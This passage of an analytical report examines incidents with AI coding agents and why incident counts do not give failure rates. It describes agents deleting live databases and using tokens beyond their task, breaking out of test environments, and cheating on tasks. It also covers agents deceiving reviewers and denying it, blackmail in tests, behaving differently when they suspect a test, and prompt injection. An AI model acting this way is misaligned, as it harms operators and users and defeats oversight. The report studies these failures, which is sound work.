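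The two accounts mostly agree on what happened but differ on what to call it. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any tool or by hand. That is true of the permission, but an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it. This agent reportedly chose the step itself, and Amazon doesn't discuss that choice in its statement. Both the choice and the permission were faults as Avižienis and colleagues define the term, and correcting either could have prevented the outage. The label "user error" is no more informative here than "human error" was in the older outage studies.

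The accounts also seem to conflict about an earlier outage. The Financial Times quotes Amazon as saying that the cause was user error "in both instances", but Amazon said in its own statement that the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". The Decoder reports Amazon's position as being that the earlier event happened but did not harm any AWS service that customers use, in which case both statements can be true.

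### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane).

The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a login mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The volume held live data, and Railway's API deleted it in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

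The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. PocketOS resorted to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms the main events but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, though he admits that Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions by programs had no such delay. Railway has now added one. It also recovered the data, so the loss of three months of bookings that Crane described was temporary.

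Crane wrote his post a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Anyone who rated the incident from that post would have called the harm irreversible. A few days later, after Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported the recovery, "severe but recoverable" would have been a better description. Reports written that early may tend to overstate lasting damage, although they can also miss damage that nobody has found yet.

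Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. He treats this as a confession, but the command and the token are much better evidence. The model wrote the explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, and a model can produce a fluent explanation of an action whatever led to it.

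### A lost television season

Similar reports continued in the second half of 2026. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a working database after mistaking it for a test one. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data.

The case that drew more attention may not have involved an agent. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that sources had told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company gave an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The agent, they said, deleted the whole project. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

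By the next day, TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* included this denial, but its opening sentence stated as fact that an AI agent had deleted months of work. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) left the question open in its headline. Priestley (2026) agreed with the broadcaster in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

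Everyone agrees that the edit was lost and the backup failed. The raw footage survived, and the editors have to recut the season from it. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports a delay until 2027. Whether the story belongs in a database of agent incidents depends on whether Aftonbladet's anonymous sources or TV4's investigation is right. TV4 is in a better position to know, but it also has an interest in how the story makes it look.

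### How the incidents compare with the predictions

| Incident | Trigger | Permissions | Missing safeguard | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS cost service, December 2025 | Agent reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | The engineer's own, broader than expected | Approval by a second person | Interruption of 13 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent tried to fix a login mismatch | A token for the whole account | A delay or confirmation before deletion | Old backup at first, then all data |
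| Developer's database, July 2026 | Agent mistook live data for test data | Unrestricted | A complete backup | Partial |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | A working backup | New edit from raw footage |

**Changes** triggered the three undisputed incidents, and more than 65% of the 547 coding failures arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. This is weak evidence for the fourth prediction, that changes set off most outages, because a coding agent's job is to make changes, so nearly any failure will involve one. The prediction also concerned changes to the agent itself, such as a new model version. Issue reports often don't record the version, and none of the accounts of the three incidents traces the failure to an update of the agent.

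**Excessive permissions** are the clearest pattern. In the three undisputed cases, the agent could do far more than its task required. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion even if the model had made the same wrong guess. Such a limit would fit Littlewood and Strigini's recommendation to put the critical function in a small, separate part that engineers can test.

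Limiting permissions doesn't prevent every incident. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent needed permission to delete things because Grigorev had asked for a clean-up, and the fault lay in its information about which system was live. Grigorev later wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent carry out the changes from start to finish.

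**Backups** failed much as they did in the older studies. One of the internet services Oppenheimer studied lost its records after its tape backups had been broken for a year and a half. At PocketOS, a single command could apparently delete the backups along with the original. Keeping two copies on separate disks protects against a disk failure, but protecting against an agent's mistake also requires that the agent's login can't reach both. However, a deletion followed by a quick restore rarely makes the news, so famous incidents will show a higher share of failed backups than a random sample would.

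Severity is the least certain comparison, because hardly any report gives the loss in money or hours, and a handful of well-known incidents can't establish the shape of a distribution. The losses range from a $2,400 bill to a season of television, which is consistent with a heavy tail.

### What the counts leave out

None of these records includes the total amount of agent use, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The 547 failures could have come from one million sessions or one billion, and whether the tools are dangerous depends on which. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but it means little without knowing how many changes people and agents each made.

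Suppose a company's engineers make 100,000 changes by hand and cause 20 outages, while its agents make 5,000 changes and cause two. The agents' outage rate is twice as high, at 0.04% against 0.02%. But with only two outages, the 95% confidence interval for the agents' rate runs from about a quarter of the engineers' rate to seven times it. The company could truthfully say it had no evidence of a difference, even though the agents might be much worse.

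Rising counts don't necessarily mean a rising failure rate either. In Al Hasan and Biswas' data, the number of failure labels per month went from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and 182 in August, fell to 99 in October and reached 179 in December. If use of these tools quadrupled from June to August, their failure rate may not have risen. The count also depends on how many users report failures.

Press coverage also affects which incidents become widely known. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway user johanstivenrengifo describes asking the platform's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The user says the agent deleted the database and its disk and left an empty one in their place. The post received no replies. Crane's account of a similar deletion spread widely, perhaps because it involved stranded customers and a written "confession". The Railway user's account,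 if accurate, is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that this agent submits every destructive operation for review, unless the deletion came before that safeguard.

Selective reporting can make the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose losses follow a Pareto curve with an $\alpha$ of 1.5, and a loss four times as large is twice as likely to reach the public. The chance of a report then grows as the square root of the loss, so the reported losses follow a curve with an $\alpha$ of 1. They appear to have no stable long-run average, even though the real losses have one, and an insurer who set prices from news stories would charge far too much.

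Duplicates are easier to deal with, at least within one collection. The AI Incident Database groups three reports about PocketOS under incident 1469. Al Hasan and Biswas removed issues that described the same event. Adding up counts from several collections would bring duplicates back, because the same deletion may appear as a GitHub issue, a database entry and a case in a company's white paper.

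Many of those who publish the figures also sell related products. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, and Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian. CodeRabbit, which Nolan cites for the finding that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human code, sells code reviews. Amazon sells Kiro, and Railway uses its post about the deletion to recommend its own tools for agents, so both have an incentive to understate the problem rather than overstate it. The figures from all these companies may still be accurate, but outsiders can seldom check them.

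Even a company's internal incident records can change. In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week, including a six-hour failure that blocked checkouts, according to Fortune (2026). An internal document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, Nolan reports, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The published accounts don't establish whether the deletion was a cover-up or an ordinary correction.

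### What an incident report would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes more detailed incident records, arguing that public information is rarely enough to explain an agent's failure. It divides possible causes into three groups. System-related causes come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual causes come from the situation, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Cognitive causes are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system or access to it, and information about the tools it used. Developers and operators would have to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

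The PocketOS deletion shows why all three kinds of information matter. The log would show whether the model ever saw a sign that the volume held live data. The system documentation would show which instructions Cursor had given it. The tool's description would show whether Railway's interface indicated that a deletion also removed the backups. Crane published the command and the model's later explanation, but these don't fully answer any of these questions. The public accounts of the AWS outage contain even less, quoting only one phrase about what Kiro decided.

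Legal duties to report incidents are still narrow. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law defines these mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so if an agent deleted a small company's database, that would normally not count.

Estimating rates and losses would take two more entries in each report. One is exposure, such as the number of runs the operator's agents completed that month. The other is the loss in money or working hours, with a date and a later correction. For PocketOS, the loss might first have been entered as three months of missing bookings, then corrected to a weekend of emergency work for Crane and his customers.

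## Which agent failures have no counterpart in software data?

Better incident reports would make it easier to estimate how often agents fail. But forecasting from past failures also requires assuming, as every model of random failure does, that nothing in the system searches for its weak points. In the formula for failures per request, $p(x)$ depends on what users happen to ask and $q(x)$ on the system's faults. Neither rises because a safeguard is weak somewhere. For example, a billing program with a leap-year fault doesn't seek out the dates that trigger it.

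Agents sometimes do something similar. An ordinary program that lacks permission to open a file stops with an error message, whereas an agent may try another way to finish its task. Take the gate on the file server that stops all but one in 10,000 wrong deletions. If an agent makes $k$ different attempts and each gets through with probability $g$, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-g)^k.$$

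With 100 attempts, the chance is about 1%, a hundred times the chance for a single attempt. It would be higher if the agent learned from each refusal. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that agents with a broad goal and access to real systems can cause damage without having an agenda of their own.

### Agents that went past a limit

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model host, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes this as a prominent case of reward hacking, or getting a high score without really doing the task.

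METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same number after the July attack. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

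METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the task's bounds. Agents that got around routine security or monitoring score higher, and the top tier is for agents that could resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7, and it may rank these too leniently, since Goel and colleagues found that models judge similar models too favorably.

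In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But if an agent had erased its traces well, the incident would probably not be on the list, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that nobody caught or reported.

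Cheating can also inflate success rates. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. If a benchmark counted such runs as successes, an agent that scored 50% would, at that rate, have solved only 42% of the tasks without cheating. In one case, an agent that had accidentally seen the right answer widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. Faulty code can also produce a wrong margin of error, but not in order to make a result look plausible to a reviewer.

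### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites and servers: running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

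The best-known case took place on 18 July. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model wrote on a form that it might have seen someone matching "the description" near the scene. The site gave no description of the perpetrator, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes.

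The tip went into the site's spam folder and nobody investigated it. That prevented harm, but it also left the police with no reason to complain to Anthropic. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an article on an automated news site, lists the dates in the police statement. Anthropic seems to have found the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

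### Rates that depend on opportunity

Anthropic has searched an unusually large number of transcripts for a more serious kind of incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

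Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The rate was far higher when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. AISI had deliberately given it internet access for a security exercise, and it lacked the safeguards of Anthropic's released models.

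The rates differ so much mainly because Claude had no opportunity to reach an outside system in most of the 481 million transcripts. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to review them more closely, and counting only those gives one incident per 2.3 million transcripts. Even that denominator includes many runs in which the model had no reason to attack anything. The ideal measure of exposure for failures of this kind would be the number of runs in which an agent could exceed its limits and would gain something by doing so, but nobody seems to count those runs.

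### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

A test can create such opportunities on purpose and give every model the same ones. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file that another team was still using.

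| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures are averages over the 25 scenarios, and no operator's work has that mix. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would also score 0.8%. The figures also depend on how well the graders recognise cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the tool it uses to count cheating on benchmarks may miss cases.

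### Do such jumps look like debugging?

Rates can also change sharply between models from the same company. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often. In Adams's IBM data, a tenfold increase in use cut the failure rate only three- to fivefold.

Ordinary debugging can also produce a large drop in failures. In Nagel and Skrivan's radar program, one mistake caused about 80% of the wrong outputs, so correcting it would have removed most of them. But a programmer who corrects a line of code knows what changed. With a new model, a lower failure rate could mean that it stays within limits in general, that it has learned to behave well in scenarios like the test, or that it recognises the test. Kutasov and colleagues saw training produce near-perfect test results without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere.

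The two results also aren't enough to forecast the next model's rate. It would be about 1% if the model improved by the same factor, but a change in training could just as well bring the old behaviour back.

### When the model suspects a test

An ordinary program behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test. In 96% of cases in UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

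Let $s$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $f_1$ its failure rate in those runs and $f_2$ its failure rate in the others. The test then measures

$$f_{\text{test}} = s f_1 + (1-s) f_2.$$

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of runs, and the test measures a failure rate of 3%. If suspicion makes no difference to its behavior, the rate in real use could also be about 3%. If the model never fails when it is suspicious, all the failures fall in the remaining 4% of runs, and the failure rate among those is 75%. The second case is extreme, and a model can mention that it may be in a test without acting on it, but the test result alone can't rule that case out. More runs help very little, because the model is unsuspecting in so few of them. Of 300 runs without a failure, only 12 would come from an unsuspecting model, which supports an upper bound of 22%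 on the failure rate, compared with 1% for all 300.

Suspicion could also make test results look too bad, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may treat an attack as harmless. To check this, Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its four incidents to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions, so believing it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

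Operators can monitor agents in real use instead of relying on tests, but this may also be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Attackers

Computer security may be a better precedent than software reliability, because security engineers already assume that someone is searching for weak points. Ordinary users send a rare input $x$ with the probability $p(x)$ given by the operational profile, but an attacker who knows that the agent fails on $x$ can send it every time. The relevant risk is then the highest failure probability $q(x)$ that the attacker can find, and an operator can learn very little about it from the average over users' requests.

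The main attack of this kind on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least some of the time.

Contests like this give a good count of attempts. In other data from Gray Swan, which may also include attacks through ordinary conversation, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts on 26 models succeeded, or 2.8%. At that rate, 25 independent attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. So an operator's risk depends much more on who attacks than on how many attempts they make. Contest data also can't show how often criminals attack a real refund agent.

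Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks on one model also worked on another. Switching providers would therefore stop some attacks, but an operator couldn't treat two models as independent barriers.

### Insiders

Most of the incidents in METR's catalogue had no outside attacker. The agent misused legitimate access it had been given for a task, as an employee might. Companies already have to plan for trusted people who make mistakes, break rules under pressure or come under someone else's control. An agent that follows hidden instructions in an email resembles an employee deceived by a fraudster. The usual precautions also suit agents, such as limiting their access to what they need, requiring a second person to approve large payments and keeping records that the agents can't change.

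Comparing agents to employees who abuse their access helps more with choosing controls than with estimating rates, because few companies publish how often such abuse happens and the available data on agents come mostly from simulations. The Jerusalem Post reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other insider-style misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios. Those scenarios threatened the model with replacement or gave it conflicting goals, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary office work. More recent case studies from Anthropic include agents that altered records or hid a code change. They show what to look for but not how often it happens in use.

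Agents running on the same model share its tendencies, so misconduct by one is stronger evidence about the others than one clerk's dishonesty is about other clerks. Unlike an employee's actions, an agent's can also be rerun from the moment before it went wrong, with one detail changed at a time, as Anthropic did with its edited transcript. Asking the agent what it did is less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models UK AISI tested on security tasks cheated, and most denied it.

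### Are these ordinary mistakes after all?

Many of these cases also have a more ordinary explanation, which is that people gave an agent bad instructions or too much access. Anthropic's rules for the web-page task banned logins, purchases and several other actions but not form submissions, so the false police tip was partly a specification error. The four cybersecurity incidents began with a wrong network setting. An AI-written entry in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies three of them as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that no model had decided to break out.

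The repairs were largely conventional too. After its incident, UK AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring its tests in real time and reconsidered their design (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In a security company's experiment, Dang told five frontier models to cheat (*What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*). A fixed rule about which tool calls to allow reduced successful cheating by about 79%.

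Instructions and permissions explain only part of this behaviour, although focusing on them is good advice for prevention. Scientific American reports that some prompts in UK AISI's test were misconfigured, but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Gray Swan's results are stronger evidence, because all the models faced the same scenarios and their cheating rates still ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

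The two kinds of cause also make each other worse. A wrong permission in ordinary software can stay harmless for years because no input happens to reach it. An agent that looks for ways around an obstacle will tend to find such a mistake sooner than it would by chance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's models had made use of various misconfigured sandboxes, but that none of these cases compromised an outside system.

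Operators therefore have reason to work on both permissions and model choice. Nobody has tested Dang's rule in Gray Swan's scenarios, but if it reduced cheating by 79% there too, Gemini 3.8 Flash would still cheat in about 13% of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs without the rule and would cheat in about 0.2% with it.
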